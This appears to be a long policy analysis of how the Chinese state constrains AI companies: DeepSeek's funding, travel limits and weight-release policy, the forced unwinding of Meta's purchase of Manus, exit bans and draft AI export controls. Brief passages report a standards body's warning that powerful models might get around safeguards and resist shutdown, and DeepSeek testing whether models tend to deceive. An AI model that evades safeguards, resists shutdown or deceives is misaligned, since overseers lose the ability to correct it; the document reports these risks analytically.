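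If they are right, a private exit becomes less likely, whatever the state's legal powers. A founder who habitually asks what Beijing would want is unlikely to plan to act without it, and would probably take a decisive system to officials unprompted. But a company with a long record of loyalty might attract less scrutiny, which would help a founder who was only pretending to be loyal.

Another reading of the crackdown is that officials came to regret its cost. The campaign destroyed much of the market value of Chinese companies listed in the United States, and the economy was slowing. When the CAC fined Didi, Sun (2022), in *Didi Fined Over $1 Billion for Violating Cybersecurity Law*, thought the penalty might signal that the company could return to normal. When Ma gave up control of Ant, analysts said much the same about that company and expected it to list eventually, according to RTHK's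 *Ant Group shake-up sees Jack Ma give up control* (2023), though Ant said it had no plans to do so. Ma gave a rare speech promoting AI in December 2024, and the Private Economy Promotion Law came two months after the February 2025 meeting.

Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* (2020) gives a milder account of the crackdown, judging the regulators' demands "too technical to be persecution". Many governments require financial companies to have minimum capital and licences for credit reporting, and Ant had grown very large without meeting some of these requirements.

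Johnson argues that the crackdown began a lasting effort to put private capital under Party direction, and cites a December 2021 speech in which Xi signalled that the campaign was far from over. The easing since then counts against a strong version of this claim, because officials who cared only about control would not have eased off to reassure investors. Still, they kept the powers they had used. An AI company might now hope that officials would hesitate to damage a national champion during a weak economy, but it could not rely on that hesitation if they thought the company's next act would be irreversible.

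## DeepSeek: founder control, state investors and travel limits

Ant and Didi ran into trouble when they tried to raise money from the public. For almost three years DeepSeek needed no outside money, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had more freedom than most heads of Chinese technology companies.

### A laboratory inside a hedge fund

Liang started DeepSeek in 2023 inside High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had founded that trades using computer models. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek entirely from its own balance sheet until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). In a 2023 interview, Liang said he had no commercial reason for the research. High-Flyer also insisted that its AI models had nothing to do with its trading.

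The newsletter ChinaTalk took these statements at face value in January 2025, arguing that DeepSeek was not a government front because it worked so differently from the industries the Chinese government usually backs. That is a reasonable inference about the company's origins, but we cannot conclude from it how officials would treat DeepSeek once it mattered to them.

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek without demanding quick returns, one of the things a company would need to attempt a private exit. No investor could press Liang to sell his best model instead of keeping it. But hedge funds are regulated, so securities regulators could have hurt DeepSeek by acting against its parent.

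Officials became much more interested in DeepSeek after January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Within two months, Chinese organisations in education, healthcare and justice were using it (Cao, 2025, *Guardrails needed for AI growth*). Liang attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February. On 4 March, Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the annual session of the national legislature, cited companies such as DeepSeek as proof that an open and sharing approach to innovation was right.

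### Passports and travel approval

The Information, an American technology news site, reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had collected passports from some of its staff, and that officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were screening investors before they could meet its managers. Both claims rest on unnamed sources.

Provincial officials did the screening, while DeepSeek held the passports, and it is unclear whether officials had told it to. The company had its own reasons to keep engineers at home, since rivals abroad might hire them or learn its methods. But about two weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported, also from unnamed sources, that the authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. If DeepSeek knew this, it might have collected the passports without waiting for an order.

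China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport unlawfully. An engineer at DeepSeek could presumably have asked for his back, but the authorities, as well as his employer, probably wanted the company to keep it.

In May 2026 Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported a broader limit that required AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba, to get approval before travelling abroad. Officials and managers of state companies have long worked under similar rules, but applying them to staff of private companies was new. One employer's personnel policy could explain the passports at DeepSeek, but a rule that covers several competing companies probably came from the state, even if the companies handle the requests. Without a published order, nobody outside can tell which staff the rule covers or how someone could challenge a refusal.

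Requiring approval for travel is weaker than a departure ban, which stops a named person at the border and features in the Manus case. The approval requirement doesn't slow research in Hangzhou, but it makes relocation much harder. A laboratory that wants to leave China has to get its researchers out, and a group of them asking for permission at the same time would reveal the plan. The list of employees who need approval would also show officials who the key people are.

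### The first round: money without votes

In 2026 DeepSeek dropped its policy of refusing outside capital. It wanted to pay for more computing power and better employee benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. DeepSeek has never announced the funding round and, as a private company, has no routine duty to disclose information, so the figures come from people involved and from its investors' filings.

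Most accounts put the raise at about 50 billion yuan, or a little over $7 billion, with about 20 billion yuan coming from Liang himself. Dina loosely calls this a controlling share of the raise, but it was 40 per cent of the new money and bought him only about 5 or 6 per cent of the company. His control comes mainly from what he already held. Among outside investors, Tencent was considering putting in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

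The valuation is less certain. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said DeepSeek was worth about 400 billion yuan after the investment. The luggage maker Anhui Korrun, which had money in one of the participating funds, told its stock exchange that the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent, which implies about 351 billion. Jiuan Medical, another listed company, reported paying 750 million yuan for roughly 0.21 per cent, which implies about 357 billion. The filings are better evidence than an anonymous source, although they do not specify what rights the shares carried. The source's figure is higher than the filings imply by about the size of the round, so someone may have added the new money to a valuation that already included it.

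The terms were unusual. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, which summarises a report by The Information, investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages, got no voting rights and could not sell for five years. In a Chinese limited partnership, the managing partner runs the business and the limited partners share in the profits. The partnership is therefore DeepSeek's shareholder and Liang casts the partnership's votes, so Tencent could invest billions without gaining a formal say in what DeepSeek trains.

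China's state-backed AI investment fund was the only exception. It invested directly in DeepSeek and kept its votes.

Earlier press speculation had the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main chip investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, leading the round. Jiang reports that it did not lead it. The Big Fund is easy to confuse with the AI fund because its third phase supplied most of the AI fund's money when the state set that fund up in January 2025. The AI fund's stake cost about 980 million yuan, or about 2 per cent of a 50 billion yuan round. That matches the share of the first round that state investors reportedly provided, and Yicai did not name the fund among the investors in the second round. The AI fund therefore almost certainly joined in June and provided more or less all of the state's money.

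At the valuation in the Korrun filing, 980 million yuan bought about 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, too small a stake to win or block a vote. The state's special management share in ByteDance's Beijing unit was also tiny, but it came with a director and a veto over the editor-in-chief. No similar rights have been reported at DeepSeek.

The direct stake may still be useful for the information it brings. Under the Company Law, any shareholder in a limited company can read and copy the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, and can ask to see the accounting books. A limited partner in Liang's partnership does not have these rights at DeepSeek itself. The fund could find out how much DeepSeek spends on chips and what its board has formally decided, though those documents probably would not include test results.

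Liang told investors before the round that research came before short-term profit. According to Jiang's source, he said DeepSeek was interested only in what would make its models more intelligent. He also promised to keep publishing open models. Investors accepted this and gave up their votes.

### The October round and the planned listing

The second round was about twice as large, though DeepSeek has not disclosed its size either. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* puts it at nearly $16 billion in October 2026 and lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

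Company records that appeared in November, reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, support the figure. Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership used for the second round, holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, which was worth about 615.5 billion yuan after the investment. That puts the stake at about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in earlier press reports and, at November's exchange rate, to The Information's $16 billion. DeepSeek's registered capital rose from about 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan, an increase equal to 17 per cent of the new total, so the investors bought new shares and their money went to the company, not to existing owners.

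| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Size | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation afterwards | 350 to 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Largest known investors | Liang, Tencent, CATL | Tencent, CATL-backed funds |
| Share from state investors | 2 per cent | 27 per cent |

State investors reportedly provided 27 per cent of the October funding. The records make this plausible. China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, and an entity under Citic Securities, a state-controlled broker, each contributed about 7.7 per cent. For the 27 per cent figure to be right, China Telecom and others would have to make up the remaining 11 or 12 per cent.

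State investors bought 2 per cent of DeepSeek's earlier funding round and 27 per cent of the later one. The later round sold only about a sixth of the company, so state investors own a little under 5 per cent of DeepSeek in total. Outside investors from both rounds, private and state, own about a quarter at most. Liang and the other original holders, who may include staff, own the rest.

Most of the state's shares in DeepSeek may give it no vote either. China Mobile and Citic hold theirs through Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership whose manager votes its 17.3 per cent stake. If the terms follow the first round, the manager is Liang. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in November that he still had control.

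The state can also influence DeepSeek without formal control. China Mobile and China Telecom run much of the country's network and many of its data centres, and DeepSeek took outside money largely to pay for computing power. An investor that also sells the company something essential can make its views known without a vote. The Party also appoints the top managers of the large state companies, so a request from China Mobile's chairman could be made on the Party's behalf. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the state's influence over DeepSeek grew more through these relationships than through its votes.

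Liang's reliance on High-Flyer had protected him from this. The October money lets DeepSeek buy far more chips than the hedge fund could have, and it also gives dozens of powerful organisations a reason to watch how DeepSeek uses them.

Reuters reported in July that DeepSeek had also begun preparing to list on Shanghai's Star Market, the technology board where Ant had meant to list, and aimed to file before the end of 2026. The Star Market lets founders keep shares with extra votes, so Liang could keep control after a listing. But DeepSeek would lose much of its privacy, because it would have to publish regular financial reports and a prospectus explaining how it will spend the money raised, who controls the company and which suppliers it depends on. Managers could hardly hide a very large training run from shareholders who see the spending.

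A listing would also give officials a new chance to refuse, since the exchange reviews each application and the securities regulator has to register it. Liang could avoid all this by staying private, but his investors will want a way to sell when their five years are up.

### When DeepSeek will withhold its weights

DeepSeek built its reputation by publishing model weights. In April 2026 it released V4, then the largest open-weight model, which runs on Huawei's chips. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy on when it would withhold weights, and it describes the policy as an internal company framework, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026).

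The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area, so a model that is mediocre overall can still be in the top tier for hacking. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers:

- An L1 model is less capable in the area than the strongest open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may publish its weights after the usual safety assessment.
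- An L2 model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that other companies keep on their own servers. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to certain red lines, reduce the risks and get approval.
- An L3 model matches or beats those leading models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if the analysis finds, and internal records document, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines.

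Approval to offer a model through the website or through an API, the connection that lets other software use it, does not cover publishing the weights, because DeepSeek can filter what its own servers produce but cannot control a copy on someone else's computer. DeepSeek therefore tests any model it may publish with those filters off, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. It also tests whether a model tends to misbehave, since a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to, a distinction that 刘 (2026) draws from the policy in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

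The tiers depend on what other developers have done. If a rival publishes the weights of a model that is good at hacking, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model can drop from L2 to L1, although it is no less dangerous than before. One can argue that withholding a model achieves little when a better one is free to download, but if every company used the same test, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The red lines are supposed to limit this, because DeepSeek must still check against them any model that beats the strongest open one. DeepSeek says the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage.

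A new committee of at least seven people must approve the release of L2 and L3 weights. It has a chairperson and two vice-chairs, and its members come from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek probably set it up partly to comply with China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science, since those rules set the same minimum of seven and the committee's name follows the official term for such bodies. The rules also call for members from outside the organisation.

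Every regular member described so far works for Liang. A committee like this can slow him down and make him put his reasons in writing, but it is unlikely to overrule him on something he cares about. Liu also doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek can also rewrite the policy, since nothing in it gives outsiders the right to enforce it.

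Still, the policy is a real change for a Chinese developer. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that nine leading Chinese AI companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of their 857 models. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not announced that it will keep any particular model closed. The policy will not be properly tested until the first L3 model.

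The state probably influenced the timing. TC260, the committee that wrote the testing standard for chatbots, warned in September 2026 that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. The Ministry of Commerce had also discussed limits on foreign access with several leading developers, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. A company that sets its own rules early may hope the government will impose milder ones.

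The policy gives DeepSeek a respectable reason to keep its best model to itself, as a company planning a private exit would have to do. DeepSeek probably did not intend this, but withholding a model would otherwise look odd at a laboratory famous for giving its models away. The approval steps concern release, so Liang would not need the committee's permission to go on using an L3 model internally. However, any official who obtained the committee's written records would learn how capable the model was.

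### What the founder can decide alone

Liang has more formal power over DeepSeek than most founders have over companies of its size, but how much power he has depends on the decision.

- **Training:** Liang can choose the research goal, the size of a run and when to start it, as long as he has the chips and electricity. No rule requires him to file a model that stays inside the company, though the ethics measures could require a review of some research. He depends on suppliers for computing power, and some of them are now shareholders.
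- **Release:** He can decide alone to keep a model private. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public he needs the CAC to accept the filing. To publish L2 or L3 weights he needs his own committee, which he can probably bring round. The October 2026 draft export rules could add official approval for deploying models abroad.
- **Hiring:** He can choose whom to employ in China and what to pay them. He can't easily build a team abroad with people from Hangzhou, because they may not be allowed to go.
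- **Sale:** He can refuse to sell, and he probably has the two-thirds of votes that the Company Law requires for a merger. A foreign buyer would face a security review, and a listing in Shanghai needs the exchange and the securities regulator. Officials in Zhejiang have also reportedly screened his investors.
- **Foreign travel:** This is where he can decide least. If the reports are right, his researchers need permission to leave the country, and he very likely needs it himself.

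## Manus: a company that tried to leave China

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Its makers moved their headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, several months before the press reported that staff at private AI companies in general needed approval to travel abroad. They sold the company to Meta, but Beijing made them undo the sale. This makes Manus the best available test of whether a company can become independent of Beijing by relocating.

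### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong, who had run a software company in Wuhan, set up Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. A Singapore shell company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., followed around 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer. That was about two years before the business had a famous product. Engineers at the Beijing company wrote the early version of Manus, and Xiao still owned 28 per cent of that company in early 2025.

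Manus opened to invited users in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek. Within about two months the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner joined the board. American lawmakers asked questions about the investment because US rules in force since January 2025 restrict American funding of Chinese AI companies.

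Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) explains how those rules push Chinese founders abroad. American investors commonly require companies to move key staff out of China, close their Chinese business and stop serving Chinese customers as a condition of investment. It is not public whether Benchmark's contract required this, but Manus did much of it. After the round it closed its China offices, laid off staff and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

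On 29 December 2025 Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press estimated at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. The deal closed almost at once. Investors received their money and employees moved into Meta's Singapore offices.

### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) said it would work with other agencies to assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export control, technology transfer, data and overseas investment. It did not accuse anyone of breaking them.

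In March Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, who both lived in Singapore, went to Beijing after the NDRC called them to a meeting. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. They could travel inside the country and faced no charges. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance, not a formal ban. When asked on 2 April, MOFCOM said it was not aware of the situation.

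On 27 April, the office that runs the security review of foreign investment issued a one-sentence order prohibiting the purchase and telling the parties to cancel it, as reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). The order named no party and gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that officials had never before used the review rules to reverse a completed deal. They had used other means to bring about Didi's delisting.

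### Who owns Manus now

Undoing the sale took about five months. Bloomberg reported in May that it was unclear how anyone would separate Manus's technology from Meta's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*. Meta nevertheless began dividing the two businesses soon after the order and stopped sharing data. On 11 August, Manus told users that it would soon be independent again and that some of them would lose data created since the sale.

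Most of the old investors bought the company back for about $2 billion, close to what Meta had paid. Tencent, the venture firms HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and ZhenFund, and Manus's own managers took part. Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, kept its proceeds and did not join the buyback. Tencent bought most of the stake that Benchmark would have held and became the largest shareholder, with a minority stake, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*, which summarises the Financial Times.

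On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million from new and existing investors, led by the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG Capital. *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控*, an article in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, Lianhe Zaobao, puts the company's value after the round at $4 billion, so the new money bought about an eighth of it. A person close to the deal told the newspaper that Chinese capital now dominates the company's ownership. Some of the money may come from outside China, since the newspaper describes IDG as a long-established dollar fund.

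Manus still has its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised on the day of the announcement were in Beijing, and it is preparing a product for the Chinese market.

### How the order reached a Singapore company

On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The review office drew its authority from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which took effect in January 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), by a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, explains how the measures work. A foreign investor must file before investing in military sectors, or before taking control of a business in other important sectors, which include internet services and "key technologies". Control can mean a majority of the shares, but influence over staff, finances or technology may also be enough. The review has stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials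 can extend the last. They can then approve the investment, attach conditions or prohibit it. If the investment has already gone ahead, they can make the investors undo it.

The measures, like the Foreign Investment Law behind them, cover investment in China made "directly or indirectly". In the Chambers reconstruction, buying the Singapore company was an indirect investment in a business that engineers had started in Beijing. The analysis also stresses that the order, in its translation, bans the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project", since a project can include people, code and data wherever they are registered. O'Melveny reads the word the same way.

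The lawyers may be reading too much into the word "project". Chinese officials routinely call an investment a "project", and the Chinese phrase can equally mean the project of acquiring Manus. Xinhua's English version refers to "the Manus acquisition project". The purchase is banned under either reading, but only the lawyers' reading suggests that officials claimed authority over a technology wherever it goes.

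The sources also disagree about what Manus left behind in China. Morgan Lewis writes that the founders had dissolved the original Chinese company. The Straits Times reported in March that Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was still registered, and FrenchWeb's *La Chine interdit de sortie de territoire les fondateurs de MANUS* mentions entities in both Beijing and Wuhan. The reports that name surviving companies are more specific and probably right. If so, Beijing had ordinary legal authority over part of Manus, and the order is a weaker precedent for acting against a company that has closed everything in China.

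Other laws would have been less useful to officials. Export and data rules can restrict the transfer of technology, but they do not let regulators reverse a change of owner. The list of controlled technologies also did not clearly cover AI agents, a gap that Beijing has since considered closing. A competition review would have been slow and would have required officials to publish their reasons.

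Manus and Meta could not seek reconsideration or sue, because Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. The measures do let a company consult officials beforehand, change its plans or offer conditions, so talks probably took place and failed, according to the Chambers analysis. TikTok, which faced a forced sale in the United States, at least received published reasons and a Supreme Court hearing, though it lost.

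### How departure bans work

Several bodies can order a departure ban, and immigration officers enforce it at the border.

| Who decides | Ground | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Police, prosecutors, criminal courts | The person is a suspect or defendant, or has a sentence to finish | Exit and Entry Administration Law |
| Civil courts | The person has an unresolved civil case | Exit and Entry Administration Law |
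| Departments of the State Council, the central government | Leaving might endanger national security or interests | Exit and Entry Administration Law |
| Tax authorities | The person owes tax and has given no security for it | Tax Collection Law |
| Ministry of State Security | Leaving might endanger national security or seriously damage national interests | Counter-Espionage Law |

Xiao and Ji faced no charges, which makes the first ground unlikely. The NDRC could have relied on the third because it is a department of the State Council, but no agency has published a legal basis for keeping them in China.

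Officials would now find it easier to give one. RYT9's *จีนคุมเข้มเข้า-ออกประเทศ* (2026) reports that State Council rules in force since 15 September 2026 let them stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export controls, or if their departure would affect the country's industrial or technological security. The second ground requires no offence. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported later that month that travel limits now also cover the spouses and children of people whose work the state considers paramount to its security. A researcher who goes abroad alone therefore has a strong reason to come back.

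A citizen can in principle ask for reconsideration of an exit ban or sue the agency that imposed it, but people often learn of a ban only at the airport, and a court is unlikely to overrule a judgement about national security. The agency should lift the ban once the grounds for it no longer exist, but the general law sets no deadline.

Informal guidance is even harder to challenge, because there may be no decision to contest. Xiao and Ji regained their freedom to travel by satisfying the regulators, after about five months in which the restriction had in effect served as security for a deal between other companies. The Financial Times reported in August that Beijing planned to lift the restriction after the sale was cancelled, and both men attended a product launch in Singapore in September, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

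### The two sides' accounts

Meta said the purchase "complied fully with applicable law". In March it said it expected an appropriate resolution, and it complied once the order came.

Beijing never officially explained what the danger was. Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, from a state-media account that often explains government thinking, argues that Chinese AI companies can still expand abroad. It acknowledges that the order was unusual in its timing and force, and points to intense international competition in AI. State media accused Manus of shedding its Chinese origins to escape regulation. Sing Tao Headline's *防AI华企外流︱中国叫停美资收购Manus 两创始人禁离境* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says that the Party's National Security Commission joined the investigation and that a report to senior leaders called the sale a "conspiracy".

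Zhou attributes the order to a desire to keep technology, data and engineers in China, stop others from copying the move to Singapore, and deny an American rival a leading Chinese product. According to the Chambers analysis, founders had been using China's cheap engineering talent and infrastructure to build companies, then selling them abroad.

The order could also have given Beijing leverage before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, since Beijing could offer to lift it. O'Melveny called the timing "hardly accidental", but linked it to the wider AI rivalry. Beijing's later conduct does little to support a bargaining motive. It had the sale undone, and there is no public sign that it ever offered to let Meta keep the company. Regulators had also told other start-ups, including Moonshot AI, not to take American money without approval, which looks more like a lasting policy than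 a bargaining tactic.

### What held the company

Manus's registration in Singapore gave it almost no protection. Control of the technology was not Beijing's main source of power, because the code had already left China, Meta had built it into its own systems, and no order could erase what Meta's engineers had learned. Manus also has no large model of its own. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Lianhe Zaobao that its value lies in making other developers' models more useful and cheaper to run. Manus's founders and engineers were therefore a large part of what Meta had bought.

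Officials restricted the two founders a month before issuing the order and lifted the restrictions after the parties had complied. This suggests that officials saw the founders as their strongest leverage over the deal. They also had leverage over Meta, which sells a lot of advertising to Chinese companies, and over three of the investors who had to return money, which were Chinese or did most of their business in China.

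If Xiao and Ji had refused to come to Beijing, the review office could still have issued the same order, because the measures don't require the founders to be present. Morgan Lewis argues that the order's force would have depended on the parties' remaining ties to China, such as family, staff, customers and the buyer's own business there. Officials could have pressured Meta through its advertisers, Tencent through its regulators and the founders through their relatives. Meta might still have given in to protect its Chinese revenue, but it would have had much more room to delay or refuse, and the founders could have kept working for it. A buyer with no business in China and founders with no close family there could probably have ignored the order, if the founders accepted never going home.

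That would be little help to a company seeking a private exit. Manus needed only about a hundred people and could rent other companies' models. A laboratory training a leading model would have to move many more researchers, who now need permission to travel, and find thousands of chips abroad. It would also become subject to another government. Morgan Lewis points out that American regulators may treat Beijing's reach over a relocated company as proof that it is still Chinese, and therefore restrict investment in it.

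Relocating put Manus's founders out of Beijing's reach for eight or nine months, from the summer of 2025 until March 2026. That is about the longest lead that Greenblatt's Plan C assumes for a company acting alone. They used the time to build a business and sell it. A laboratory that had already built a decisive system before it left might need no longer than that, but officials would have far more reason to stop its people at the airport.

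## The October 2026 draft export controls on AI models

Beijing undid the sale of Manus through an investment review, partly because China's list of controlled technologies did not clearly cover AI agents. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed to fill that gap and others with Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, 23 of them in AI. If the proposal becomes final, a company will need a licence to send the core technology of its largest or best-ranked models abroad.

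### The catalogue and the interim register

The two ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. Companies may not export technology in the catalogue's prohibited part, and they need a licence to export technology in its restricted part. For other technology, companies only have to record the export contract with the authorities.

In recent years most additions to the catalogue have covered rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where the rest of the world depends on China, according to ChinaTalk (2026). CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the version now in force, treats the latest battery entries as a sign that China believes it leads the world in those technologies. The catalogue already has two entries related to AI, on personalised recommendation technology and AI interfaces, which the ministries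 added in August 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

The draft proposes 40 additions, 14 prohibited and 26 restricted. Of these, 6 of the prohibited entries and 17 of the restricted ones concern AI, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibited AI entries include tools that write and disguise malicious code, and high-performance agents for defence or core government systems. The restricted AI entries include the core technology of large models, some AI agents, the design of advanced AI chips, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

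The licensing rules are still a draft, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register on MOFCOM's website before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export had already begun. It must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value, according to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

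ChinaTalk found no earlier revision that came with an interim register, and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. A company that registers tells officials what it has and who wants it, but registering does not give it a licence.

Reuters reported in July that the authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October draft is milder, since it would still let foreigners use any Chinese model over the internet. MOFCOM says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft, so they may have talked officials out of a broader limit. Officials may also have only been testing the idea.

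On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, which may be too strong, because the published rules require companies to register but do not describe officials deciding whether to accept or refuse them. The post was also meant to reassure the industry. Still, if it is accurate, two competitors had dealt with the authorities within a week of the announcement, before there was a final rule.

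### Whether the rules are final

The ministries took comments until 15 November and had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also treats it as a proposal, but it refers to the comment period in the present tense and may have been written earlier.

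The ministries published the final text of the previous revision on 15 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025), more than six months after they published the draft on 2 January. The same pace would bring the AI rules into force in late April 2027. Companies have to keep registering until the rules take effect.

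### The tests for large models

The restricted entry covers a large model's core technology, including its weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. It applies to any model that meets one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 operations | None known |
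| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Ranking | Global top ten on a public measure | No official list, probably many |

Press reports and lawyers disagree about whether a model must also be trained on sensitive data for the controls to apply. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes the rule as covering models that are trained on "important data" and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. The CAC broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If Bloomberg is right, the rule would not cover a model trained only on ordinary web text, whatever its size.

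The wording of the draft, as the lawyers report it, shows that Bloomberg combined two entries. One restricts models that a company offers as a service after training them on important data. It makes exceptions for data that anyone can lawfully obtain and for models in which important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, if the company also meets several safety conditions. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that these exceptions do not release a model from the separate entry on core technology. That could not be so if every test required important data. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and ChinaTalk also list the compute, size and ranking tests as alternatives.

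A model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law, falls under the prohibited part instead, so the company could not export it at all, even if the data stayed in China.

The compute threshold is the same as one in a 2023 American executive order and a California law. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2×10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. American limits on chip sales are a major reason for the gap.

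The size test is therefore the one that covers Chinese models now. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model works on any given task, so a very large model can take relatively little computation to train. Counting parameters, or individual weights, therefore identifies such models better than counting training operations. A company could still avoid the rule by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but that would become a disadvantage if larger models keep performing better. In September Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

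The ranking test is much vaguer. It covers models ranked in the top ten for overall performance, specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other measures by mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms. The draft doesn't name these organisations or platforms, and rankings often disagree. Akin notes that the test applies at the time of export, so a model could need a licence in March but not in June because ten better models had appeared.

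A company that stays below all three thresholds could still face export restrictions. According to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制*, Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM, with the State Council's approval, temporarily ban or restrict the export of a technology outside the catalogue.

### What counts as an export

Chinese companies sell AI abroad in many ways, and the draft treats these methods differently. According to MOFCOM's published answers to reporters, the deciding factor is whether restricted technology leaves China.

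| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells the technology to a foreign owner | Needs a licence |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run on its own servers | Needs a licence |
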